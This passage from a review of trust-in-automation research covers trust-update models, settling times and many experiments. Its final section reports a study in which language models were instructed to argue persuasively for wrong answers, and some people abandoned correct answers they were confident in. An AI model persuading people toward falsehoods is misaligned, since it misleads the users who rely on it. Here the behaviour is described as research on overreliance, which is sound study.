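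The model also leaves out the individual successes and failures, since trust simply glides toward T*. Several related models put them back in. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues explain, Jonker and Treur made the change in trust proportional to the difference between a person's latest experience and their present trust. Gao and Lee similarly blended previous trust with what the operator currently believes the automation can do. If a success counts as 100 and a failure as 0, a simple model of this kind is

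T(n) = a T(n−1) + (1 − a) × outcome

For a light that is right 80% of the time, average trust approaches 80 along the same smooth curve as before, but each person's reactions never shrink. At a trust of 80, a right reading adds two points and a wrong one subtracts eight, whether it is the thirtieth trial or the thousandth. Each operator's trust would keep varying around 80 with a standard deviation of about nine points, so a group average could look settled while every member was still reacting to each outcome.

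The basic first-order model also treats good and bad performance the same way. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* instead uses one linear equation when performance is good and another when it is poor. The researchers fitted these equations to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Their model reduces the effect of performance near either end of the trust scale to keep trust within the scale. The model allows trust to fall quickly and recover slowly, but it does not make someone with 500 trials of experience react less than a beginner with the same level of trust.

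### The Beta model

In Guo and Yang's model the movements shrink for a different reason, which is that people accumulate evidence. Each person has two running totals, α for evidence in the aid's favour and β for evidence against it. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values between 0 and 1, and predicted trust is its mean:

trust = α / (α + β)

The starting totals α₀ and β₀ represent the prior. Their ratio sets the initial level of trust, and their sum D₀ = α₀ + β₀ sets how firmly the person holds it. Each success adds a fixed amount wₛ to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount w_f to β. Biswas and colleagues used as a benchmark an even-handed learner who follows Bayes' rule, which is the special case where wₛ = w_f. When w_f is larger than wₛ, failures have extra weight in the strict sense.

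To illustrate the model, Guo and Yang set wₛ to 20 and w_f to 50. Suppose the pump operator has these weights and starts with α₀ = 60 and β₀ = 40, so initial trust is 0.60 and D₀ is 100. The light is right on 80% of readings.

| | α | β | Trust | Effect of a success on the next trial | Effect of a failure on the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | 60 | 40 | 0.600 | +0.067 | −0.200 |
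| After 5 trials (4 right, 1 wrong) | 140 | 90 | 0.609 | +0.031 | −0.109 |
| After 50 trials (40 right, 10 wrong) | 860 | 540 | 0.614 | +0.005 | −0.021 |

The operator's trust is almost the same in all three rows, but a failure at the start would lower it by 20 percentage points, while a failure after 50 trials would lower it by only two. Each failure adds 50 to β, which is half of the operator's total evidence at the start but less than 4% of it after 50 trials. In a first-order model driven by outcomes, the drops would be nearly identical in all three rows, because they would depend only on the current level of trust.

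Experiments with repeated failures provide some support for shrinking reactions. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants rated their trust in an automated system at each intersection of a drive. Their trust grew at first, dropped drastically when they discovered the system was imperfect, and recovered as it worked well again. The first poor performance lowered trust much more than later ones did. The Beta model predicts this pattern for someone who begins with little evidence. It would also happen if people learned from the first failure that the system can fail at all, since they could not learn that again from later failures.

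### Where trust settles in the Beta model

Let r be the aid's reliability. After n trials, the expected number of successes is rn and the expected number of failures is (1 − r)n. The two totals are then

α = α₀ + n r wₛ

β = β₀ + n (1 − r) w_f

As n grows, the starting totals become negligible and n cancels out of the ratio, which leaves

T* = r wₛ / (r wₛ + (1 − r) w_f)

If wₛ and w_f are equal, they cancel and trust settles at r, so a person who weights successes and failures equally ends up calibrated. With r = 0.8, wₛ = 20 and w_f = 50, the final level is 16 / (16 + 10), or 0.615. Whatever the prior, trust settles about 18 points below the aid's reliability, and more trials will not close the gap.

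The shortfall comes from the unequal weights, not the Beta distribution. Suppose another operator's trust moves 2% of the way toward 1 after each success and 5% of the way toward 0 after each failure. This operator's reactions don't shrink with experience, but their trust also averages 0.615 in the long run because the ratio of the two weights is the same.

The formula is easier to use with odds. A light that is right 80% of the time has odds of four to one, and multiplying those odds by wₛ/w_f gives the final odds of trust. Working backwards from the final ratings in the picture experiment (56.6, 73.8 and 81.6) gives estimates that a failure weighed about 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 times as much as a success. These estimates are rough because they assume that the ratings had settled and meant the same as percentages, and neither assumption is certain to hold. They do suggest that the factor of 2.5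 in Guo and Yang's illustration would be rather high for that task.

### How quickly the gap closes

The same expected totals show how fast trust approaches its final level. Let m = r wₛ + (1 − r) w_f, which is the average amount of evidence that one trial adds. After n trials the two totals add up to D₀ + mn, and since r wₛ = mT*,

T(n) = (α₀ + mnT*) / (D₀ + mn)

Subtracting T* from both sides gives

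T(n) − T* = (α₀ − D₀T*) / (D₀ + mn)

Initial trust is α₀/D₀, so α₀ − D₀T* equals D₀ times the starting gap. The share of the starting gap that remains after n trials is therefore

D₀ / (D₀ + mn)

For the pump operator, D₀ is 100 and m is 16 + 10 = 26. The gap falls to 10% of its starting size after 35 trials and to 5% after 73. The first-order model with a = 0.9 takes a different number of trials to reach these levels.

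| Trials | Gap left in the first-order model (a = 0.9) | Gap left in the Beta model (D₀ = 100, m = 26) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 49% |
| 10 | 35% | 28% |
| 22 | 10% | 15% |
| 35 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 73 | 0.05% | 5% |

The Beta model closes more of the gap than the first-order model over the first 15 trials, then falls behind. It closes half the gap in four trials, but each further halving takes longer. Shrinking the gap from 10% to 5% of its original size takes 38 trials, more than all the trials before that point, whereas the first-order model needs only seven. If people learn as the Beta model describes, a researcher who uses a 5% criterion instead of a 10% criterion will report a settling time about twice as long. A short experiment would also probably miss the slow changes in later trials.

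These figures use the expected numbers of successes and failures, but real sequences vary. With a light that is right 80% of the time, 35 readings will contain seven wrong ones on average, but five or nine would not be unusual. With the weights in the example, this variation gives the operator's trust a standard deviation of about nine percentage points after 35 trials and nearly seven after 73. That will often be more than what remains of the starting gap. For an operator who starts at 0.90, the gap falls from 28.5 points to just under three after 35 trials. Chance differences shrink more slowly than the gap, with the square root of the number of trials, so one person's trust could take well over 100 trials to stay within a narrow fixed band around its final level.

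### How well the Beta model fits

Guo and Yang tested their model on ratings from 39 people in Yang and colleagues' study. Participants steered four simulated drones and checked the drones' images for threats, while a detector warned them of danger. The detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most of them, the estimated weight of a failure was larger than that of a success, which is better evidence of a bias against failures than the raw size of the drops in trust. The starting totals also tended to favour the drones, so people generally began with a positive attitude.

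To predict each person's trust, Guo and Yang first estimated which values of α₀, β₀, wₛ and w_f were common among the other 38 people. They then adjusted these values to fit the person's own first ten ratings and one in every ten after that. The typical error (root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek.

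The comparison is less decisive than it looks from those numbers. Guo and Yang modified both rival models to use only the record of successes and failures, while Xu and Dudek designed theirs to learn from people's interventions too. The Beta model was also less accurate when the person whose trust it was predicting gave ratings less often. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

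Guo and Yang suggest that their Beta model did better partly because the effect of each outcome declines with experience, while the rival models use linear rules. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. For example, the Beta model always keeps trust between 0 and 1, whereas the linear models can produce values outside that range. Comparing the Beta model with one that has separate weights for success and failure, but keeps those weights constant, would test more directly whether reactions shrink.

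The Beta model's formula makes trust converge whenever the weights are positive and reliability is fixed, so a good fit cannot establish that trust settles. The participants' ratings are stronger evidence. Guo and Yang observed that most participants' trust varied at the start and then stabilised, although a few people's trust kept fluctuating or stayed very low throughout.

Because the Beta model assumes fixed reliability, an experienced user's trust adapts slowly in the model when reliability changes. Suppose the pump operator has seen 100 readings from a light that is right 80% of the time, and then a damaged sensor reduces its reliability to 50%. The operator's totals add up to about 2,700, so each new reading changes trust very little. Trust would take 77 more readings to move halfway to its new level, compared with seven in the first-order model with a = 0.9. A real operator might well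 react sooner, because a run of wrong readings suggests that the light has changed. Lee and Moray's participants lost a lot of trust after the fault on trial 40, even though they had already seen dozens of trials without a fault.

Guo and Yang list this assumption among the limits of their model. They also assume that each outcome is either a success or a failure and that the person learns it immediately. Those two conditions fit the alarm light with its hourly log better than a medical aid whose mistakes are discovered months later, if at all.

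### Deciding from remembered cases

The Beta model adds every trial to the same two totals, so it cannot describe an operator who trusts the light in dry air but not in steam. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues use a model that has no trust variable and instead stores each trial as a separate memory of the situation, the choice and the result. To make a new decision, the model combines the results of earlier cases, giving more weight to those that are recent or resemble the present one.

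The study compared the model with 16 people who each completed 572 trials of a visual search task. On each trial, participants chose between automated guidance, which appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, and a human commander's guidance, which was always right but took five seconds to arrive. They could see the age of the automation's data, the number of sensors it used, or both. The automation failed whenever its data was more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor, so an attentive participant could learn when to avoid it. The model predicted how long the search would take with each kind of guidance and chose the faster one.

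When participants chose the automated guide, they were mostly right to do so, and the model closely matched them on this. It was less accurate about how often they were right to avoid the guide when they had only one of the two clues. Blaha and colleagues think people may have carried over what they learned from one version of the task to the next, which the model could not do.

In this kind of model, each new case has less influence as memories accumulate, much as in the Beta model. But old memories fade, so recent trials keep more influence than they would in the Beta model, and trust would respond sooner to a change in the aid's reliability. Learning also depends on the situation. An operator who remembers hundreds of readings in dry air but only three in steam could be slow to change their mind about readings in dry air and still change it easily about readings in steam.

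The participants and the model both overestimated how often the guide was right, whereas the Beta model predicts an underestimate when failures have extra weight. One possible reason is that people who have learned to choose the guide only in favourable conditions mostly see it succeed. They would then remember those cases accurately but overestimate how well the guide performs overall.

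## How many interactions pass before trust settles?

In the experiment that measured this most directly, people's trust in a simple aid levelled off after 13 to 26 trials, depending on how accurate the aid was. A useful benchmark for this speed is the number of trials someone with a perfect memory would need to work out the aid's reliability by counting.

### How fast a perfect counter could learn

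Suppose this perfect counter watches the pump operator's light, records whether each reading was right, and uses the share of right readings as an estimate of the light's reliability. If the true reliability is r, the estimate after n trials has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). By the normal approximation, it falls within a distance d of the truth 95% of the time when

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

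For a light that is right 90% of the time and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.01, or 35 trials after rounding up.

| Reliability | Trials needed to be within 10 points | Trials needed to be within 5 points | Margin of error after 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 11 points |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 14 points |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 16 points |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 18 points |

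Halving the margin of error in an estimate of an aid's reliability takes four times as many trials. Less reliable aids also take more trials to judge, at least down to 50% reliability, because their results vary more.

The formula doesn't work for an aid that never fails, because r(1 − r) is then zero and so is the number of trials it gives. The counter can instead work out which reliabilities would make an unbroken run of successes unlikely. A light that is right 90% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of being right 29 times in a row, so it takes 29 successes to rule out a reliability of 90% or lower.

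A real operator might need fewer trials than the counter if the manual gave them a good idea of the light's reliability, or more if they forget some outcomes. Their trust can also settle long before they know the reliability precisely, since it only has to stop changing.

People seem to make up their minds early. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins in virtual reality. The arm chose the right bin 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The students pressed a button when they felt they understood its reliability well, again when they noticed a change, and once more when they felt confident about the new level. Furuya and colleagues found that the students judged the arm's reliability before they had enough evidence for a high-confidence inference.

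This was early, judging by the length of the session. To know the arm's reliability to within ten points, someone who counted perfectly would need to see it sort 73 objects if it was 25% or 75% reliable, and 97 if it was 50% reliable. The arm took four seconds per object, and participants completed 37 rounds in about an hour, so even without breaks they could have watched only about 24 objects per round on average. Most of them had to judge two levels of reliability from those.

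### Trust in four quality monitors

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, tracked people's trust in an automatic quality monitor at a simulated drinking-glass factory. On each trial, the monitor turned on a red light if it classified a glass as faulty and left the light off otherwise. The 21 participants, mostly university students, had no other information about the glass. They chose to pass or examine it, saw its true condition, and won or lost a fictional $100. They then rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7.

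Each participant used four monitors for 30 trials each, and knew that each block of trials used a different monitor. The first was always right. The other three were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on average, and participants used them in random order. Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest across all four monitors became 0 and their highest became 1, then averaged the ratings over people and over the latest five trials.

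Trust in the perfect monitor levelled off at 1 after 13 trials. Trust in the imperfect monitors started at around 0.6. It levelled off after 20 to 25 trials for the 90% and 80% monitors, and after trial 26 for the 70% monitor.

If trust had settled by then, people stopped revising it while the evidence was still weak. After 20 to 25 trials, someone who kept a perfect count of successes and failures would estimate the 90% monitor's reliability with a margin of error of 12 or 13 percentage points, and the 80% monitor's with a margin of 16 to 18 points. For the 70% monitor, the margin would be about 18 points after 26 trials. Thirteen successes in a row would not rule out an 80% monitor, which has a 5.5% chance of such a run.

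The number of failures people had seen by that point varied much more than the number of trials. On average, they had seen about two failures with the 90% monitor, four or five with the 80% monitor and eight with the 70% monitor. Trust could settle after a certain amount of experience, regardless of how many failures it includes. The design could also have produced this pattern, since every block had the same length and nobody's trust could appear to settle after trial 30.

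Yu and colleagues also compared how much single outcomes changed trust at different points in a block. Failures changed it less as people gained experience. The effect of successes seemed to grow over roughly the first nine trials, peak between trials 10 and 18, and then shrink. They interpret these phases as learning, adjustment and fine-tuning. The Beta model predicts the later shrinking but not the early growth, which may not be real because the difference between the first two phases was not statistically significant. The boundaries between the phases are also imprecise, because the researchers averaged the effects over ten trials, a third of the block, to reduce noise.

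### Why the settling times are uncertain

Yu and colleagues judged when trust had settled by looking at the smoothed curves, and the same curves can support different readings. *Do I Trust a Machine?*, published a year later by the same team, appears to describe the same experiment, since the task, the number of participants analysed and the test result for the final ratings are identical. This time, the researchers wrote that trust in the 90% monitor levelled off from trial 19, while trust in the 80% monitor was stable at first but rose slightly from trial 15. Trust in the 70% monitor declined steadily from before trial 10, eventually reaching 0.33. Someone reading only this second account might conclude that trust in the 80% monitor settled early and then shifted, and might doubt that trust in the 70% monitor settled at all.

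The smoothing also makes trust appear to settle later than it did. If every participant's trust reached its final level on trial 9 and stayed there, the average of the latest five ratings would level off four trials late, on trial 13, because until then it would include ratings from before trial 9. Smoothing can flatten the curve too. Neighbouring points share four of their five ratings, so they can differ by at most a fifth of the scale, however sharply trust changes on a single trial.

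The fixed order is mainly a problem for the perfect monitor. Participants used it first, while they were still learning the task and the rating scale, which might have slowed them down, but they also had no earlier monitor to compare it with. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference between 13 trials and 20 or more came from the monitor's accuracy. The comparison among the other three monitors is fairer because their order was random, although everyone used them after 30 trials without a failure.

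The claim that trust in the 70% monitor levelled off after trial 26 rests on the last few trials of the block, and trust might have fallen further in a longer one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that capturing the whole process may take more than 30 trials, but some participants already found 30 too long. The researchers suggest asking for a rating only every third trial, or inferring trust from reliance.

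Individual ratings can also change a lot while the average stays flat. Across the three imperfect monitors, a single failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58, which is more than half the scale. With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, roughly four people in ten will see at least three failures in a row in 30 trials. Because the failures came at different times for different people, such drops could leave the group's average almost unchanged.

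### Does a correlation of 0.9996 show that trust was calibrated?

At the end of the blocks, average trust in the four monitors correlated almost perfectly with their accuracy (r = 0.9996). Yu and colleagues conclude that people correctly perceive a system's accuracy and adjust their trust to match it. But trust can correlate this closely with accuracy without being equal to it.

Average final trust fell almost exactly linearly across the four monitors, by about 22 points for each ten-point drop in accuracy. If trust had matched accuracy, it would have fallen by only ten points each time. Trust ended at 1 for the perfect monitor and at about 0.33 for the 70% monitor, so the averages for the 80% and 90% monitors must have been close to 0.55 and 0.78.

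These numbers don't show that people trusted the weaker monitors too little either, because each person's ratings were rescaled to their own range. A score of 0.33 corresponds to a 3, on the distrustful side of neutral, for someone whose ratings ran from 1 to 7, but to a 5, on the trusting side, for someone whose ratings ran from 4 to 7. The rescaling makes it easier to compare the shapes of people's curves but removes the information needed to tell whether their trust was at the right level.

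The correlation uses only four group averages, so it also leaves out disagreement between participants. In pairwise comparisons, the final ratings differed significantly except between the perfect and 90% monitors and between the 90% and 80% monitors. People had clearly learned to tell a good monitor from a poor one within 30 trials, but that is a weaker result than calibration.

Participants followed the 70% monitor less as their trust fell. This is harder to justify, because they had no other information and could only expect to do worse by overriding it.

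### A longer task with drones

In the drone experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants completed 100 trials and had much more to do, since they had to keep switching between steering the drones and checking their images. Guo and Yang report that participants first completed 30 practice trials of steering and eight of both tasks together. The main session took about an hour, with a five-minute break halfway. After every trial, participants rated their trust, their confidence and how reliable they thought the drones were.

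Yang and colleagues modelled settling as a first-order process, so it might seem possible to compare its time constant with the settling times in the glass experiment. However, they modelled the running average of trust, which settles much later than trust itself. If trust approaches its final level exponentially with time constant τ, the share of the starting gap left in the running average after n trials is

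(τ/n) × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

With a time constant of ten trials, trust gets 90% of the way to its final level in 23 trials, but its running average takes about 100 trials, the length of the whole experiment, to get that far. A researcher who estimated the settling time from the running average would overestimate it more than fourfold.

The individual ratings that Guo and Yang analysed are a better guide. Most people's ratings stabilised within the session, which is good evidence that trust usually settles within 100 trials on this task. There isn't good evidence for a more exact figure.

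### Driving over weeks

The best example from driving is the adaptive cruise control study that Walker and colleagues describe, in which trust levelled off after the fifth of ten drives. The drives took place over two months, so the fifth came about a month in if they were evenly spaced.

Five drives are not comparable to five trials, because cruise control may slow down for another car many times during a single drive. A driver could count each slowdown as a success or a failure, or count only the moments when they had to take over. A driver also learns little from the twentieth time the system follows a car along a clear, straight road. All ten drives used the same route, so trust may have levelled off because the route had few surprises left. Kraus et al. wrote in 2019 that researchers did not yet fully understand how trust in driving automation builds up and changes during use.

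### The claim that trust is calibrated within 20 interactions

In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) credits Desai and colleagues with showing in 2013 that operators calibrate their trust to a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions.

Desai and colleagues report in their abstract that trust showed inertia, but they give no number of interactions. Yanco, who co-wrote the study, summarises the experiments in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* and does not mention 20 interactions there either.

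According to Yanco, participants had to guide a robot along the correct path, avoid hitting objects and finish quickly while doing secondary tasks. Their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve people received no feedback about the robot's confidence, and 16 did. The researchers compared four patterns of reliability and measured the area under the trust curve. An early drop in reliability affected trust during the run differently from a drop in the middle or near the end. Feedback improved how people divided control, but it also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often.

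This design works well for studying when failures do the most damage, but poorly for measuring how long calibration takes, because reliability changed during the run. An operator who had correctly learned the robot's initial reliability would have had to learn again after the drop.

Kalluri's summaries of other studies also call for some caution. Kalluri describes the same 2021 meta-analysis as covering 69 studies in one passage and 142 in another, and credits Yang and colleagues with finding that trust changes sharply at around 70% to 80% reliability, which closely resembles a suggestion that Yu and colleagues made about their quality monitors. The simulation can't supply the missing evidence, because Kalluri checked it against the average strength of the links between trust and other factors, and says that the shape of its trust curves over time could not be fully validated. The figure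 of 20 should not count as an experimental result until someone identifies the data behind it.

### Comparing the studies

| Task | Reliability | What people saw of the outcomes | Length | When trust levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting glasses (Yu and colleagues) | 100% | The true condition of every glass | 30 trials | After 13 trials |
| Inspecting glasses (same study) | 90% and 80% | The true condition of every glass | 30 trials per monitor | After 20 to 25 trials |
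| Inspecting glasses (same study) | 70% | The true condition of every glass | 30 trials | After 26 trials, if at all |
| Steering drones and finding threats (Yang and colleagues) | 70%, 80% or 90% | The detector's performance, while also steering | 100 trials in about an hour | Within the session for most people |
| Driving with adaptive cruise control (described by Walker and colleagues) | Depended on the situation | Whatever happened on the road | Ten drives over two months | After the fifth drive |
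| Guiding a robot along a path (Desai and colleagues) | Changed during the run | The robot's mistakes, and its confidence for some people | Separate runs | No settling time to compare |
| Watching a robot sort objects (Furuya and colleagues) | 25%, 50% or 75% | Every object the robot sorted | 37 rounds in about an hour | Trust not tracked; people judged reliability after at most about 24 objects on average |

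The glass experiment made learning about as easy as possible. The monitor gave one of two answers, and participants found out within moments whether it was right. Its errors were random, so participants didn't have to learn when it was likely to fail, and they had no other task to attend to. Most real automation lacks at least one of these features, so 20 to 25 trials looks more like a lower limit for imperfect aids than a typical figure. Even this lower limit is uncertain, because an operator with firm expectations from training might hardly change their trust from the first day onward.

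The tasks also differ in how much people can learn from a single interaction. When a monitor approves a glass, the participant sees at once whether it was right. When a drone's detector reports no threat, a participant who is busy steering may pay little attention to whether it missed one. A driver may go months without meeting a sharp bend or stationary car that cruise control handles badly. People could therefore have the same number of interactions but see very different amounts of evidence.

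Laboratory aids also fail far more often than many of the systems people use at work, because an experimenter needs enough failures to study in an hour. Suppose the pump operator's light were right 99% of the time, and the operator's trust levelled off after 25 readings, as it did for the better monitors in the glass experiment. The chance that the operator had not yet seen the light fail would be 78%. Even someone who kept a perfect count of failures would need about 380 readings to estimate the light's reliability to within one percentage point, the difference between one failure in 100 readings and two. The operator's trust might look settled for weeks and still change considerably after the first failure.

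## When does trust fail to settle, or settle at the wrong level?

In the glass experiment, each monitor's reliability stayed the same for a whole block, and participants found out after every trial whether the monitor had been right. Trust can take longer to settle, or settle at the wrong level, when an aid's reliability changes, when it fails at an unlucky moment, or when people never learn whether its advice was right. Some people's trust doesn't settle even under good conditions.

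### Aids that get better or worse

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) studied an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. Participants played geologists testing soil by its colour. On each trial they saw the aid's recommendation, and then, for 1.2 seconds, an image of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. They then chose the colour they thought was more common. Every ten trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they could trust the aid.

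Before each block of 50 trials, the researchers told participants that they were moving to a new location. Participants knew that local conditions could affect the aid's accuracy, but they never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

The first experiment compared an aid that improved from 50% with one that got worse. The second added a group whose aid started at 70%.

| Group | People | Aid's reliability in each block | Trust | Accuracy of participants' choices |
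|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening | 45 | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50% | Started high, rose slightly, then fell | Fell |
| Improving from 50% | 53 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Improving from 70% | 49 | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100, 100% | Rose over four blocks, then levelled off | Stayed between 80% and 85% |

Surprisingly, the study by Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab found that trust fell steadily among people whose aid improved from 50%, even after the aid had become perfect.

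Slow learning can't explain this fall in trust. Someone who counted every outcome from the start would have estimated the aid's reliability at 50% after the first block and 75% after the last, because it was right on 225 of the 300 trials. The estimate would have ended far below the aid's final reliability, but it would have risen. Giving failures extra weight doesn't explain the fall either, since a perfect aid has no failures, and even in the Beta model every success raises trust. The participants must have missed many of the successes or given them no credit.

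One reason is that they had only their own eyes to check the aid against. If a person is right with probability q and the aid with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share of trials equal to

rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

A person who judges the colour correctly 60% of the time would agree with a useless aid on 50% of trials and with a perfect one on 60%, so even a perfect aid would seem wrong on two trials out of five. For a person who is right 80% of the time, agreement rises from 50% with a useless aid to 80% with a perfect one, which is much easier to notice. This may help explain why trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when participants were more confident in their own ability. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that these participants felt better able to assess the aid.

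The group whose aid started at 70% made the right choice on at least 80% of trials even in the first block, so 80% is a reasonable guess at how often people would choose correctly without help. Anyone still checking the aid should therefore have noticed it improve from 50% to 100%. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab suggests that participants quickly learned to ignore a poor aid and became less likely over time to check whether it had improved. Furuya and colleagues likewise found that people judge a robot's reliability before they have enough evidence, and people who have already decided have little reason to keep checking.

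But participants can't have ignored the aid completely, because their choices became more accurate as it improved. Practice is an unlikely explanation, since accuracy fell in the group whose aid got worse. They may have followed the aid only when they couldn't tell which colour was more common. A good aid helps most on those trials, but without outcome feedback participants couldn't see that it had been right. When they had a clear impression of the colour, the aid could only agree with them or appear to be wrong.

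Trust recovered when the aid started at 70% reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues chose this level because earlier research by Wickens and Dixon suggested that less reliable aids don't help their users. They advise waiting until automation that is expected to improve reaches about 70% before introducing it. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for that threshold is weak. The researchers recruited the 70% group separately, so the two improving groups may have differed from the start. In the first block, the 70% group trusted their aid less than the 50% group trusted theirs, and the 70% group's trust fell during that block. With only two starting levels, the experiments also can't show where between 50% and 70% the change occurs, or whether there is a sharp threshold.

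Trust and reliance also moved in different directions, which measuring only trust or only accuracy would have hidden. People whose aid improved from 50% chose more accurately while reporting less and less trust. People whose aid improved from 70% reported more trust, yet got at least 15% of choices wrong during the 150 trials when following the aid would have given a perfect score.

### Early and late failures

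*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials that Jaguar Land Rover ran with a driverless passenger pod between 2016 and 2018. Participants rode alone at up to 6 mph for nine four-minute laps of a test facility and rated their trust after each lap. On one lap, the pod drove towards an apparently solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres short of it and then lost power. This happened on the first lap for 25 people and on the fifth for another 25.

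Trust dropped by about the same amount whether the failure came on lap one or lap five. After the lap-five failure, trust had risen above its pre-failure level by lap seven. After the lap-one failure, it took about seven laps to return to where it had been before the first ride. The difference in recovery is even greater than these lap counts show, because the late-failure group had to return to a level that four good laps had already raised.

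By the ninth lap, the two groups reported the same level of trust. Simply counting outcomes would produce this result, since each group had experienced eight good laps and one failure. But it wouldn't explain why trust recovered so quickly after the late failure. Someone whose trust stands at 80 out of 100, and who weighs successes and failures equally, would need four good laps to make up for one failure. Proctor suggests that passengers who had already experienced several good laps may have seen the failure as a momentary glitch.

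Proctor treats the rise in trust after a failure as a recovery, but it may have taken passengers further from calibration. A vehicle that nearly hits a wall on one lap out of nine is not safe, and the passengers had no information about what had gone wrong or whether it would happen again. Their trust also can't be compared with the pod's real driving ability, because the pod was following a programmed route that included the stop at the wall.

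In another of the trials, six people took 24 trips over three days without any failures. Their trust was still rising on the third day, although more slowly than at the start of the first. Trust in the perfect glass monitor levelled off after 13 trials. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but passengers' trust may take longer to settle when a mistake could hurt them. These six may have been learning what riding in a pod is like as well as how reliable it is.

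The number of trips seemed to matter more than the time people spent on board. Forty people each rode for 32 minutes in total, and those who took eight short trips reported more trust than those who took four long ones. Each trip ended safely, so passengers who took more trips may have felt they had seen more successes. However, all the pod trials used small samples, and Proctor recommends repeating them with many more people.

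The driving study in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* used a larger sample and more than one failure. Participants watched a recording of a simulated automated car and rated their trust after each of ten intersections. At most intersections the car started to brake smoothly more than 60 metres before the stop line, but at some it braked hard in the last 25 metres. The researchers analysed ratings from 138 people and divided the rise, fall and recovery of trust into three phases: trust-building, error-awareness and trust-repair. Trust grew more slowly during trust-repair than during trust-building.

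On a drive where the car braked late at the sixth and tenth intersections, average trust began at about 77 out of 100. Participants' ratings were closest together at the fifth intersection, just before the first failure, and spread out again afterward as participants disagreed about how much one failure should count.

The researchers attribute the slower repair to participants realising that the car could make mistakes. If so, their trust was now moving towards a lower level, which would be good calibration, because a car that brakes late at one intersection in five deserves less trust than one that has never done so. Trust peaked just before the first failure, when participants had not yet seen the car make a mistake, so a full return to that peak would have been an error.

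The drive had only three good intersections between its two failures, too few to show where trust would have levelled off. Trust can't settle if failures come faster than people recover from them. The pump operator's light is right 80% of the time, so it fails once every five readings on average. If the operator needed seven good readings to recover from each failure, as the passengers did after the early failure, trust would rarely have time to level off.

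### Advice without outcome feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to persuasive advice when they never find out whether it was right. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In most conditions the adviser was a large language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) that the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer.

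The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. A helpful AI argued for the right answer every time, a mixed AI did so half the time, and an unhelpful AI never did. In the fifth conversation, the AI always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the AI's answer. Participants who received outcome feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

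| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Average confidence before the last conversation | Persuaded by a helpful AI | Persuaded by a mixed AI | Persuaded by an unhelpful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Jones and colleagues summarize the effect of feedback using only the third experiment, in which they randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. In that experiment's last conversation, the AI always argued for a wrong answer against a right one that the participant felt sure of. So 67% is the share of people whom the AI talked out of a confident, correct answer after it had given four right answers out of four. Those people had good reason to trust the AI, but their trust led them into an error.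 The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and their reliance showed no systematic change over the conversations. In the last conversation, about nine in ten switched to the AI's answer, whether the AI had been right every time or wrong every time. If reliance counts as settled when its curve is flat, theirs had settled from the first conversation, but it was not calibrated at all.

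People did notice some signs of the AI's mistakes. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the helpful AI persuaded participants in 83% of the cases where it disagreed with them, compared with 53% for the unhelpful AI. The gap was similar in the first conversation, before the AI had a track record, so participants were probably reacting to weak arguments for false answers. Afterwards, they also rated the helpful AI as wrong less often than the unhelpful one. Yet they didn't carry these doubts into the last conversation, which was about the question they felt least sure of. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel confident enough to reject a particular argument but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

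Even with feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people in the first experiment. Participants had little confidence in their own answers, so the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The rest might be due to the AI's skill at arguing or to participants' firm prior expectations. For example, someone might expect an AI to be right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had already watched it answer 20 questions. If they updated ideally, they would still expect it to be right 75% of the time after four wrong answers (18 out of 24).

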